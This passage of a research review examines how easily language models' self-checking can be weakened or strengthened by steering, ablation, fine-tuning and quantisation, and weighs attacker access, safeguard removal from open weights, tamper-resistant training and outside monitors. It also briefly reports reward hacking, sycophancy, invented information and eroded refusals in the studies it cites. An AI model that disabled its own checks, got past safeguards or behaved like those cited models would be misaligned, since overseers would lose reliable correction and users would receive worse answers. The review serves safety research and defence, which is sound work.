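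A specific change doesn't have to be large, and choosing the right features can matter much more than changing many of them. Birardi and Paulo also tried to redirect the other 49 states' prompts to Austin, always suppressing the original state's features in the same way. When they amplified about four features per attempt, chosen from a set labelled by a person, this worked for 38 states. Using their automatic labels worked for 40 but needed about 97 features per attempt. Amplifying the 100 most influential features, chosen without labels, worked for only 6.

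Self-checking involves deciding whether to restart and repairing the answer. The decision has only two options, so preventing a restart and causing one may be about equally hard, but a repair requires finding a right answer among many wrong ones. Coverage and specificity are therefore reasons to expect effectiveness to be easier to lower than to raise, but not reasons to expect the same of propensity. This fits the results for Llama, where one sentence made the model restart much more often but didn't make its restarts more successful.

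### Promoting units and suppressing them

Suppression doesn't always have the larger effect. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve LLaMA2-7B-Chat by changing individual numbers in its activations, which they call units. To find useful units, they compared activations on up to 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect answers. They then either strengthened at most 100 units or suppressed those that distinguished the answers least.

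| | Original model | Suppression | Promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 70.5% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Cause and effect | 70.8% | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 50.9% | 53.1% | 53.3% |

Promotion did better on all three tests, though barely on the last. But both methods were meant to raise accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether improving a model is easier than damaging it. The name "promotion" is slightly misleading, because the method pushes a unit in the opposite direction if that unit tends to be more active on incorrect answers. The experiment mostly shows that acting on informative units works better than damping uninformative ones.

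The experiment also shows how small a helpful change can be. Steering more units required less knowledge of which ones mattered, but accuracy on the cause-and-effect questions fell as Feng and colleagues increased the number, to 77.2% with 200 units and 73.2% with 500. With 1,000, the gain had disappeared.

#### What varies across behaviours

Some behaviours respond to steering much better than others. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and compared the results with prompting the model to behave that way. A second model scored how strongly each behaviour came through, out of 100. Steering did slightly better than prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for misaligned behaviours such as deception (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse for imitating public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against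 89.1).

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition but can't supply knowledge. If this holds for self-checking, a vector could make a model more doubtful but couldn't give it the right answer. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that their confidence direction changed how often models backtracked but hardly affected accuracy.

As Bas and Novak increased the steering strength, most traits became stronger at first and then weaker, while the answers became less coherent and less relevant throughout. Averaged over all trials, relevance was 44.0 with steering and about 80 with prompting. Bas and Novak only steered towards behaviours, so the study doesn't show whether the same traits are easier to remove than to add.

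### Comparing the results

The table puts the results together. For factual recall and ordinary reasoning, "effectiveness" means giving the intended or correct answer.

| Intervention | Direction | Size of change | Side effects | Did effectiveness change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set 26 features to zero (McKenzie and colleagues) | Weaken | Recoveries 3.8% → 2.8% | First attempts about as good | No, only propensity |
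| Add an instruction (McKenzie and colleagues) | Strengthen | Recoveries 3.8% → 14.8% | Effect on good answers unknown | No, only propensity |
| Train a smaller model on corrections (McKenzie and colleagues) | Strengthen | More restarts | Effect on good answers unknown | No, only propensity |
| Restore gates (Macar and colleagues) | Weaken | Detection 39.5% → 10.1% | Model names fewer concepts | Unclear |
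| Quieten gates without an injection (Macar and colleagues) | Strengthen | Reports 0% → 25.1% | Every report is a false alarm | No, only propensity |
| Remove refusal directions (Macar and colleagues) | Strengthen | Detection 10.8% → 63.8% | False alarms 0% → 7.3%, fewer refusals | Unclear |
| Add a trained vector (Macar and colleagues) | Strengthen | Detection up 75 points | More assertive reports | Probably improved |
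| Preference training (Macar and colleagues) | Strengthen | Detection minus false alarms −11.5 → +14.4 points | Unknown | Improved |
| Change random features, US capitals (Birardi and Paulo) | Both at once | Original answer gone in 83% | Generic or incoherent text | Intended answer in 5% |
| Change labelled features, US capitals (Birardi and Paulo) | Both at once | Original answer gone in 93% | Generic or incoherent text in many misses | Intended answer in 31% |
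| Promote informative units (Feng and colleagues) | Strengthen | Cause and effect 70.8% → 82.8% | Gain disappears with 1,000 units | Improved |
| Suppress uninformative units (Feng and colleagues) | Strengthen | Cause and effect 70.8% → 71.6% | Unknown | Improved slightly |
| Steer towards 50 behaviours (Bas and Novak) | Strengthen | Beats prompting for traits, not for public figures | Less relevant, less coherent text | Not a test of checking |

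Whether weakening or strengthening the check looks easier depends partly on the scale. Llama's recovery rate could fall by at most 3.8 percentage points but could rise by 96.2. Removing features produced 26% of the possible fall, while the instruction produced 11% of the possible rise. In Gemma, restoring the gates eliminated 74% of detections, and removing refusal directions recovered 59% of the missed ones. Measured as a share of the possible change, weakening has a slight advantage.

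Odds allow a fair comparison between increases and decreases, because a rise from 20% to 50% multiplies the odds by 4 and the reverse divides them by 4. In Llama, the removal divided the odds of recovery by 1.4, and the instruction multiplied them by 4.4. In Gemma, restoring the gates divided the odds of detection by 5.8, and removing refusal directions multiplied them by 14.6. By this measure, strengthening the check had the larger effect in both models, although the two Gemma experiments used injections of different strengths.

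Neither group put equal effort into weakening and strengthening the check. Macar and colleagues trained a vector on 8,000 examples to improve detection, but didn't train one to prevent it. A vector that prevents detection would probably need far fewer examples, because it would only have to make the model answer "No" every time. That requires no information about the activations, whereas the vector that improved detection could work only because the model already had that information.

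## Training that builds checking and training that wears it away

A prompt or a vector can bring out a check that a model already has, but improving the check usually means changing the model's weights. Training for other purposes changes the same weights. Training results are therefore evidence about how hard it is to improve a check and how easily a model can lose one by accident.

### Why copying corrections falls short

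The obvious way to teach self-correction is to train a model to reproduce examples of it. This training raises the probability of every word in an example, including phrases such as "Wait, that's wrong" that suit almost any correction. Those phrases are easy to learn, but the location of the mistake and the right replacement differ from one problem to the next. A model can therefore learn the wording of corrections without getting better at making them, as the smaller Llama seems to have done in the experiment by McKenzie and colleagues.

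In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested training by imitation on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model answered 500 competition maths problems, then was told that there might be an error and to correct any it found. It was not told whether its answer was right. The table compares the original model, two versions trained by imitation, and a version trained with the researchers' own method, SCoRe. The last two columns are shares of all 500 problems.

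| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitated its own successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Imitated wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Training the model to imitate successful corrections made it change more right answers to wrong ones, probably because every example started from a wrong answer. When Kumar and colleagues added examples with two right answers to the paired data, the model neither fixed any wrong answers nor spoiled any right ones.

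The examples also contained the original model's errors, and a model's errors change as it trains. As the model trained on the paired data, it got better at correcting a fixed set of old attempts but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in programming, a version of Gemini 1.0 Pro trained by imitation repaired 59.8% of a set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as the SCoRe version (60.6%). But its accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points when it revised its own programs, while the SCoRe version's rose by 12.2.

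#### What the reward pays for

In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, so it always practises on the mistakes it currently makes. Rewarding only the final answer still didn't teach self-correction, because a model that gets the first attempt right and keeps it earns as much as one that repairs a mistake. The model soon learned not to change its answers.

SCoRe deals with this in two stages. It first trains the second attempt while holding the first close to what the original model would write, so the model can't raise its score just by starting better. It then trains both attempts with a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward, leaving out a penalty for drifting from the original model, is

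R = r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

With α = 2, the total reward is 3 for correcting a wrong answer, 2 for giving the right answer twice, and −1 for changing a right answer to a wrong one. A model could therefore get the highest reward by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it. The model evidently didn't learn to do this, since its first attempts became more accurate.

SCoRe changed the effect of revision from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Most of that improvement came from leaving answers alone, since a model that never changed an answer would have lost nothing. The 4.4-point gain came from fixing 29 wrong answers and spoiling 7 correct ones. In Reitich's terms, the corruption rate fell from 30% to 2%, while the correction rate rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

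### Paying for a better checker

Final answers are no help in marking a proof, and a right answer can come from bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a model to check whole proofs, including its own. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when a separate checker easily found flaws. The work took four steps:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs 0, 0.5 or 1.
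2. They trained a verifier to predict those scores. It could earn full marks by giving a bad proof a low score for an invented reason.
3. Mathematicians then scored the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a second checker to judge whether the reported flaws were real. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, though the second checker did the grading.
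4. They trained a proof writer to follow each proof with an assessment of it. The proof's score counted for 76% of the reward and the assessment for 24%.

Under this reward, a worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model describes its flaws accurately and nothing if the model calls it perfect. A perfect proof that the model recognises as perfect earns 1, so the model gains more by fixing a flawed proof than by admitting its flaws.

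The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The search it used started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 critiques of each proof, or 4,096 critiques before any revision, and could continue for 16 rounds. Experts were needed less as the work went on, and in the last two rounds of training, repeated automatic checks replaced human scoring entirely.

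Joglekar and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had a model follow its answer with a "confession", a separate report on how it had behaved. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and admitting a fault didn't lower the reward for the answer, so the model had less reason to hide it. The reports could be accurate even when the model had exploited a flaw in how its task was scored. But a confession comes after the misbehaviour, so it is evidence of better monitoring, not of an ability to stop or correct the behaviour in time.

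#### Learning from the answer key

Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used no expert scores in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*. A model that can't find the flaw in its own solution often can when it also sees a correct one. They used a model with the answer key as a teacher and trained a copy without the key to give the same feedback. Qwen3-8B then used the copy's feedback to revise its solutions to hard problems for up to 20 rounds.

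On maths problems that Qwen3-8B solved occasionally but less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained checker and 20.6% with an untrained one. On problems it had failed in all 32 tries, the trained checker raised accuracy to 5.5%, and the paper's claim of a doubling apparently comes from this result. The gain was much larger on the hardest science questions, where accuracy was 21.0% with the trained checker and 2.1% with the untrained one.

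Here too, training the copy to imitate the teacher's written feedback gave no gain, and rewarding it only for correct verdicts gave little. The successful method let the copy write its own feedback and compared its word choices with those the teacher would have made at the same point.

Wu and Raghunathan also trained the solver to use the feedback. Its first-attempt accuracy on the easier maths problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, even with no checker present. The same amount of extra training on final answers produced no gain.

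#### The same training budget, spent on solving or on checking

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two uses of training directly. The researchers trained one copy of each of three Qwen2.5 models for 1,000 steps to solve maths problems, and another copy for 1,000 steps only to judge whether its own solutions were right. The checking columns show how often each version correctly judged solutions from another model, and the solving columns show average accuracy on six maths tests.

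| Parameters | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training models to check solutions barely reduced their ability to solve problems, and it shortened their reasoning. The 7-billion-parameter model trained to check used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. The two kinds of training didn't use quite the same amount of compute, though, because each step of checking practice also required generating and marking about 1,000 solutions to choose 128 from.

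Chen and colleagues conclude that training a model to solve problems doesn't teach it to check. The results for the two smaller models fit that conclusion, and the middle-sized one got worse at checking. In the largest model, training to solve improved checking nearly as much as training to check did, so the gap between the two kinds of training may not persist in bigger models.

Shorter training aimed at confidence has had mixed results. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), training Llama-3-8B to state its confidence moved many errors from the "high" category to "low", while accuracy hardly changed (from 34.5% to 35.8%). Cacioli (2026), in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, trained a similar model on 651 examples meant to raise its confidence in correct science answers. The gap between its average confidence when right and when wrong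 doubled, but meta-d′ didn't improve. A larger gap doesn't make right and wrong answers easier to tell apart if the individual ratings overlap as much as before.

### Detecting steering at the expense of refusal

In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven chat models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. The task is close to the test Macar and colleagues used on Gemma. The training set had 13,656 examples, half of them ordinary instructions, and training took about four hours on one data-centre GPU. Qwen2.5-32B's detection rate on concepts absent from training rose from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false alarms on unaltered inputs. Llama 3 8B reached only 43.3%.

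Imitation was enough this time because each example paired a set of activations with the right report, so the model could predict the report only by using the activations. In a written correction, by contrast, a model can predict most of the words without finding the error.

Training the check took little data and computing, but it weakened the model's refusals. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 1 of 100 harmful requests before training and 23 afterwards, without any steering. The training wasn't intended to remove refusals, and including ordinary instructions in the training set didn't prevent the loss.

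Gemma 2 9B lost most of its ability at school maths. Fonseca Rivera and Africa could adjust that loss after training by applying only a fraction of the weight change.

| Fraction of the change applied | Injections detected | School maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 82.8% | 73.9% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 78.1% | 70.9% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 66.5% | 67.0% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 33.2% | 58.0% |
| 1 | 95% | 13.0% | 51.1% |

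Detecting the steering didn't help the models resist it. The researchers steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five gave those answers more often after the training than before. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Part of the difference arises because strong steering made the untrained models write nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended wrong answer. Still, the trained models had learned to detect steering but not to correct for it.

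A check that was built quickly still proved hard to remove. Disabling the five most important attention heads in any one layer of Gemma changed detection by less than 3%, but disabling three heads was enough to break the check in Lee and colleagues' puzzle model. Training can evidently produce either kind of check. The steering detector was also narrow, missing nearly all vectors that pointed in directions unlike those in its training.

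### Better answers, fewer admissions of ignorance

Suppose a dog's owner asks how much of a drug to give at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model that checks whether it has enough information should ask for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that had no definite answer, for reasons such as missing details, false premises or facts that nobody knows. Another model judged whether each response abstained, meaning that it avoided a definite answer, and its judgments matched people's 88% of the time.

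"AbstentionBench: Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions" compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, the subjects the training had targeted, and the models often invented information missing from the question. One of the reasoning models, s1.1, became more accurate on answerable reasoning problems as it became worse at abstaining on unanswerable ones.

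Checking therefore fell while task performance rose, which is more than the early-failure sense of fragility requires. But that sense concerns general damage, whereas reasoning training pushes a model specifically towards definite answers. A comparable amount of training towards caution might have raised abstention just as easily.

#### Lost ability or lost habit

The main measure is how often a model abstains when it should, so a model that had become more willing to answer everything would score worse even if it could still tell which questions were unanswerable. Several findings suggest this happened. The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't act on it. On one set of maths problems, allowing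 s1.1 to reason for longer raised its accuracy and lowered its abstention, even though its weights were unchanged.

Kirichenko and colleagues are more pessimistic. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, with little increase in needless abstention, but they doubt that it fixes an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. Their evidence partly supports this caution. When they counted doubts in the models' reasoning text as abstentions, abstentions on answerable questions rose too, so some of the doubts were misplaced.

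The effect of the prompt is still evidence that the model hasn't permanently lost the ability to abstain, since a sentence can't restore an ability that is gone. It doesn't show how quickly retraining would bring abstention back, because Kirichenko and colleagues changed the prompt and not the weights.

#### Wear at different stages of training

Ordinary fine-tuning can also reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested successive versions of Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1. Training on example replies and then on preferences mostly improved abstention. But the first of these stages sharply reduced it on questions that lacked essential context, possibly because the examples included few such questions. The final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made abstention worse.

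### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation shrinks a model by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. Rounding isn't aimed at any particular behaviour, so it comes closer than reasoning training to a test of whether checking fails early.

*Bits or permutations?* (2026) reports what looks like a serious loss of self-knowledge in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice questions, and the probability it gave its chosen option served as its confidence. At 16 bits per weight, its average confidence was 0.68 and its accuracy was 0.49. Its calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.182 at 16 bits to 0.332 at 4 bits.

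Confidence stayed about the same while accuracy dropped. If overconfidence accounts for the whole gap, accuracy at 4 bits was about 0.35, not far above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. The model had become much worse at the task, and the larger calibration error doesn't show that its self-checking had deteriorated more. Asking each question with the options in four different orders was a better guide to which answers to trust, because wrong answers often changed with the order. This fix needs extra computation but no retraining.

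Cacioli measured monitoring separately from task performance. Llama-3-8B answered the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits per weight. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| | AUROC, 16 bits | AUROC, about 5 bits | meta-d′/d′, 16 bits | meta-d′/d′, about 5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 0.680 | 0.710 | 1.54 | 0.61 |
| History | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
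| Geography | 0.668 | 0.629 | 0.80 | 1.21 |
| Science | 0.643 | 0.619 | 1.44 | 1.35 |

Monitoring, as measured by AUROC, hardly changed, averaging 0.666 at 16 bits and 0.657 at about 5. Metacognitive efficiency, the ratio of meta-d′ to d′, changed erratically. Cacioli attributes this to d′, which rose in some subjects and fell in others, but that can't be the whole explanation, because meta-d′ for the arts also differed greatly between the two versions (0.86 and 0.54). The AUROC result is more believable, because three of the eight d′ values were below 0.5, where the ratio is unstable, and trivia questions don't offer the two-way choice that meta-d′ needs.

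Other studies disagree about how quantisation affects calibration. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) finds that quantisation often worsens accuracy and calibration together, and that averages can hide changes in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) finds only small changes in average confidence in most cases. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025) reports that quantisation often improved calibration in models that process both images and text, if the original model had learned from carefully selected data. These results give little support to the idea that models lose self-checking before other abilities.

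Recovery can take little work when only the level of confidence has shifted. Cacioli cites work by Liu and colleagues (2025) that recalibrated quantised models after compression. Such recalibration usually rescales confidence without changing how the answers rank by confidence, so it wouldn't restore a lost ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Pruning, which deletes weights or whole components instead of rounding them, could be more selective. A component that matters only when the model makes a mistake may look useless on a test the model mostly passes, and so may be among the first deleted. This conjecture could be tested by pruning two copies of a model, one using material that contains errors to choose what to delete, and the other using material without them.

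### Why an unused check might fade

A check affects the result only when there is something to catch. As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, so training has fewer chances to reward a good check. The method that Chen and colleagues used makes this easy to calculate. It compares eight attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight are right, none is above average and the problem teaches the model nothing. For a model that is right with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group contains at least one error is

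1 − p⁸

This is 99.6% when p is 0.5, 57% when p is 0.9 and 8% when p is 0.99. The calculation assumes all problems are equally hard. In practice, errors would concentrate in the hard problems, and the easy ones would stop providing a training signal sooner.

When errors are rare, a checker can also score well without checking anything. If a model's solutions are right 95% of the time, a checker that approves all of them is right 95% of the time. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues kept equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in the checking practice as their models' solutions went from mostly wrong early in training to mostly right later.

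The claims above are measured or follow from the arithmetic, but the idea that a check weakens from lack of use is a conjecture. A missing reward doesn't weaken a check by itself, but the weights that carry the check also change as the model learns other things. If the check rarely affects the score, nothing in training corrects those changes.

The clearest losses of self-checking have other explanations. Kumar and colleagues' model got nearly half of its first attempts wrong, so errors weren't rare. It still learned to leave its answers alone, because its reward didn't favour repairing an answer over getting it right the first time. Training may actively discourage abstention. If every training question has a checkable answer, "I can't tell" always scores zero, while a guess sometimes scores one. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this kind of reward is the cause, but they didn't vary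 it.

An experiment could separate neglect from discouragement by training copies of one model on the same problems, varying only how often planted errors or unanswerable questions appear and whether the model is rewarded for catching them. If neglect is the cause, a small share of such cases should preserve the model's checking, and brief training on them should restore checking that has weakened. Quick recovery is plausible because Tsui's 5,306 correction traces brought out an ability the model already had, but that model had never been through training that weakened its checking.

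## What the cost difference means for attackers and defenders

A very small change, such as switching off three attention heads, can disable a model's self-checking, but most outsiders can't make that change in the most capable models. Whether it is a practical threat depends on who has access to the model, who does the work of finding and making the change, and who bears the resulting damage.

### Three levels of access

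The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, describes seven ways of sharing a model, from no outside access to full release of weights, data and code. For someone trying to weaken a self-check, these amount to three levels of access.

| Access | What an outsider can change | Findings that apply | What the provider still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | The prompt | Effects of wording and distracting material | The weights, standing instructions and outside checks |
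| Fine-tuning through a provider | The prompt and, indirectly, the weights | Those above, plus gains and losses from training | The training method and outside checks |
| Possession of the weights | Everything in that copy | All of them, including ablation and steering | Nothing in that copy |

An attacker can make a model's checking less effective through conversation alone. Reitich made a model break far more working programs just by adding material to the prompt. But most of the small, precise interventions require access to the model's weights, including those on the puzzle model's three heads, Gemma's gates and Llama's 26 features.

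A provider can also react during a conversation by blocking an attacker after a few attempts. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had 10 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 7%, and an attacker whom the provider blocked after two attempts would succeed 13% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so these estimates are rough. The report's figures also concern safeguards against attack, not checks on a model's own errors.

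Some providers let customers train a hosted model on their own examples. This can cause unintended losses, such as the drop in refusals when Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that a provider can build defences into such training or repair the model afterwards. Neither is possible when someone else holds the weights. However, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers' fine-tuning can override safety guardrails even in hosted models.

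Someone with the weights can try every method on their own computer, as often as they like. Outsiders have removed safeguards from open models at small cost, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of language models altered for this purpose. Closed models' weights could also leak or be stolen, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025.

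### One search, many users

Finding an intervention often takes the most work, but only one person has to do it. Finding the puzzle model's three heads required a large set of labelled activations, but anyone with the same model could reuse the result. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. Ordinary users can benefit from the work of more skilled attackers, because one team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy.

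Defenders can spread their costs in the same way, since a developer that trains a better check gives it to every user at once. Providers of closed models can also correct mistakes later. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o had made it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month, because OpenAI can't recall downloaded copies.

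An attacker has unlimited time to search an open model, but a closed one may change before the attacker finishes. Websites that host open models can delete altered versions, which deters casual users but not someone who has already saved a copy.

### Why a spread-out check is not several checks

Developers often combine safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines this strategy, called defence in depth, as using several layers of independent safeguards. Much of the benefit comes from that independence. If a system has three checks and an attacker has a 0.8 probability of disabling each one independently, the probability of disabling all three is about 0.51.

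| How the checks fail | All three fail | At least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 51% | 49% |
| Partly through a shared component | 61% | 39% |
| All through one change | 80% | 20% |

The first row is 0.8³, or 0.512. In the second row, the attacker has a 50% chance of disabling a component that all three checks need, and otherwise a 60% chance of disabling each check separately. Each check still fails 80% of the time overall, so testing the checks one at a time wouldn't reveal the shared component.

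A check spread over many components may still belong in the last row. Gemma's check for tampering drew evidence from many sources but combined it through relatively few gates, so the extra sources couldn't protect the check once the gates failed. Self-repair has the same limit, because a backup component helps only if the later steps that use its signal still work.

Repeated attempts weaken even independent checks. If an attacker gets three independent tries at each of three checks, the chance of disabling any given check rises from 80% to 99.2%, and the chance that at least one check survives is only 2.4%. Someone with the weights can make those tries unnoticed. Weak checks therefore protect a hosted model much better, because the provider can limit attempts.

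Extra checks can also spoil right answers. If each of the three checks independently flags 5% of right answers, and any flag triggers a revision, the system revises about 14% of them. If half of those revisions introduce a mistake, the system spoils 7% of its right answers, compared with 2.5% for a single check. Requiring two checks to agree before a revision would reduce the share of right answers revised to 0.7%. But an attacker would then have to disable only two of the three checks, and enough checks to trigger a revision would still work after an attack in 10% of cases instead of 49%.

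### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reported the first safeguards for this kind of model that survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step is one update to the weights, and earlier safeguards had failed after a handful. Their method, TAR, repeatedly simulates an attack, measures how unsafe the attacked model is, and adjusts the original weights to make the attack less effective. If θ stands for the weights, training tries to minimise

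λ₁ × (average unsafety after an attack on θ) + λ₂ × (loss of ordinary abilities in θ)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each goal matters. The second term is needed because replacing the weights with noise would make a model very hard to misuse but also useless.

How the researchers measured unsafety made a large difference. Training the model to maximise the attacker's prediction error obstructed only the first few steps of the simulated attack, but training it to make its predictions about hazardous material as uncertain as possible eventually obstructed the whole attack. The researchers then tested TAR against up to 26 attacks, many of which were not used in training.

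Casper and colleagues say that papers proposing such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile examples, but the best independent result they know of is several hundred steps. Even a model that withstands thousands of steps may offer little protection, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

In 2026, Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters, searching for effective settings each time. Their main comparison left out attacks that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth. They rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing help. Every model's answers scored above 0.74 after the most damaging attack on it.

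TAR reduced this worst score by 0.12 in one Llama model, but even before any attack, it also lowered the model's score on the general test from about 45% to about 18%. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers.

Some defences worked better against much weaker tampering that used fewer training steps and mostly harmless examples. One of them, Booster, lowered Qwen3-8B's score after such an attack from 0.56 to 0.07 once the researchers had tuned it to resist that attack. Against full-strength tampering, neither of the two defences they tuned kept the score below 0.82. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be more useful against careless fine-tuning than against a determined attacker. Protection against carelessness still matters, because fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals.

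These experiments protected refusals or kept hazardous knowledge out of reach, but none were designed to preserve a model's ability to catch its own errors. TAR could in principle be adapted to do this by simulating attacks on self-checking and rewarding the model for the errors it still corrects afterwards. That might damage ordinary abilities less, since correcting errors is itself useful, but it would need testing.

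### Leaving knowledge out from the start

Removing hazardous material before training has given much longer-lasting protection than adding safeguards afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch after filtering out documents related to biological threats. They used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier reviewed some of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

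The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing subject, more than ten times the resistance of the safeguards added after training. This resembles the difference between bringing out a latent capacity and building a new one. A safeguard added later tends to suppress knowledge the model still has, so an attacker only needs to bring it back, whereas an attacker working on a filtered model has to supply the knowledge.

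Most of the cost of supplying a model with hazardous knowledge that developers filtered out may come from the data. O'Brien and colleagues consider a few thousand more training steps cheap, but the hazardous-knowledge datasets and tests they drew on had cost more than $200,000 to make. Whether filtering works also depends on how developers do it. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt with gpt-oss.

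Filtering keeps abilities out of a model, so it can't directly protect a self-check, which the defender wants the model to have. But it can limit the harm a model does after someone disables its checks. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas tendencies such as toxicity or compliance don't depend on precise knowledge. A model's tendency to check itself is probably more like toxicity or compliance.

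The filtered models could still use hazardous information in the prompt. Adding a second defence, which scrambles a model's processing of the hazardous subject, blocked this. The two defences together resisted more kinds of attack than either alone, but none of the models withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with hazardous information in the prompt.

### Checks that run outside the model

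A separate program can check a model's work without using the same weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes programs that screen requests and replies, monitor activations or reasoning text, and restrict what a model can do on a computer. If a customer's fine-tuning weakens a hosted model's self-checking, the outside checker stays the same, so it is closer to an independent layer than a second circuit in the same network. A checker built from the same model, or trained on the same data, may still miss the same errors as the model.

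This protection depends on who runs the system. Casper and colleagues call outside safeguards "trivial" to disable for anyone who has the model itself and can run it without them. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after an open release, but by their own account, the model also still lacks any knowledge it never learned.

Outside checks have limits in hosted systems too. They become less reliable if developers train a model on the checker's scores, because the model can learn to score well without behaving better. Human reviewers are too slow to read conversations with millions of users and tend to trust AI systems more than they should.

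### What the attacker gives up

Refusals restrict the user, so someone who removes them from their own copy of a model may lose nothing they wanted, but removing self-checking usually makes the answers worse. With its self-checking disabled, Lee and colleagues' puzzle model kept searching after it had found the solution. Crude tampering can do wider damage. When Hossain and colleagues put no limit on the loss of ability, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's score on the general test from 59% to 18%. An attacker who wants a capable assistant therefore has a reason to leave its self-checking alone.

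A saboteur who alters a model for other people to use has the opposite incentive. The saboteur doesn't suffer from the errors the model misses, and only has to keep the damage small enough to escape notice. Open models often pass through several developers before they reach a user, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of them could introduce harmful behaviour.

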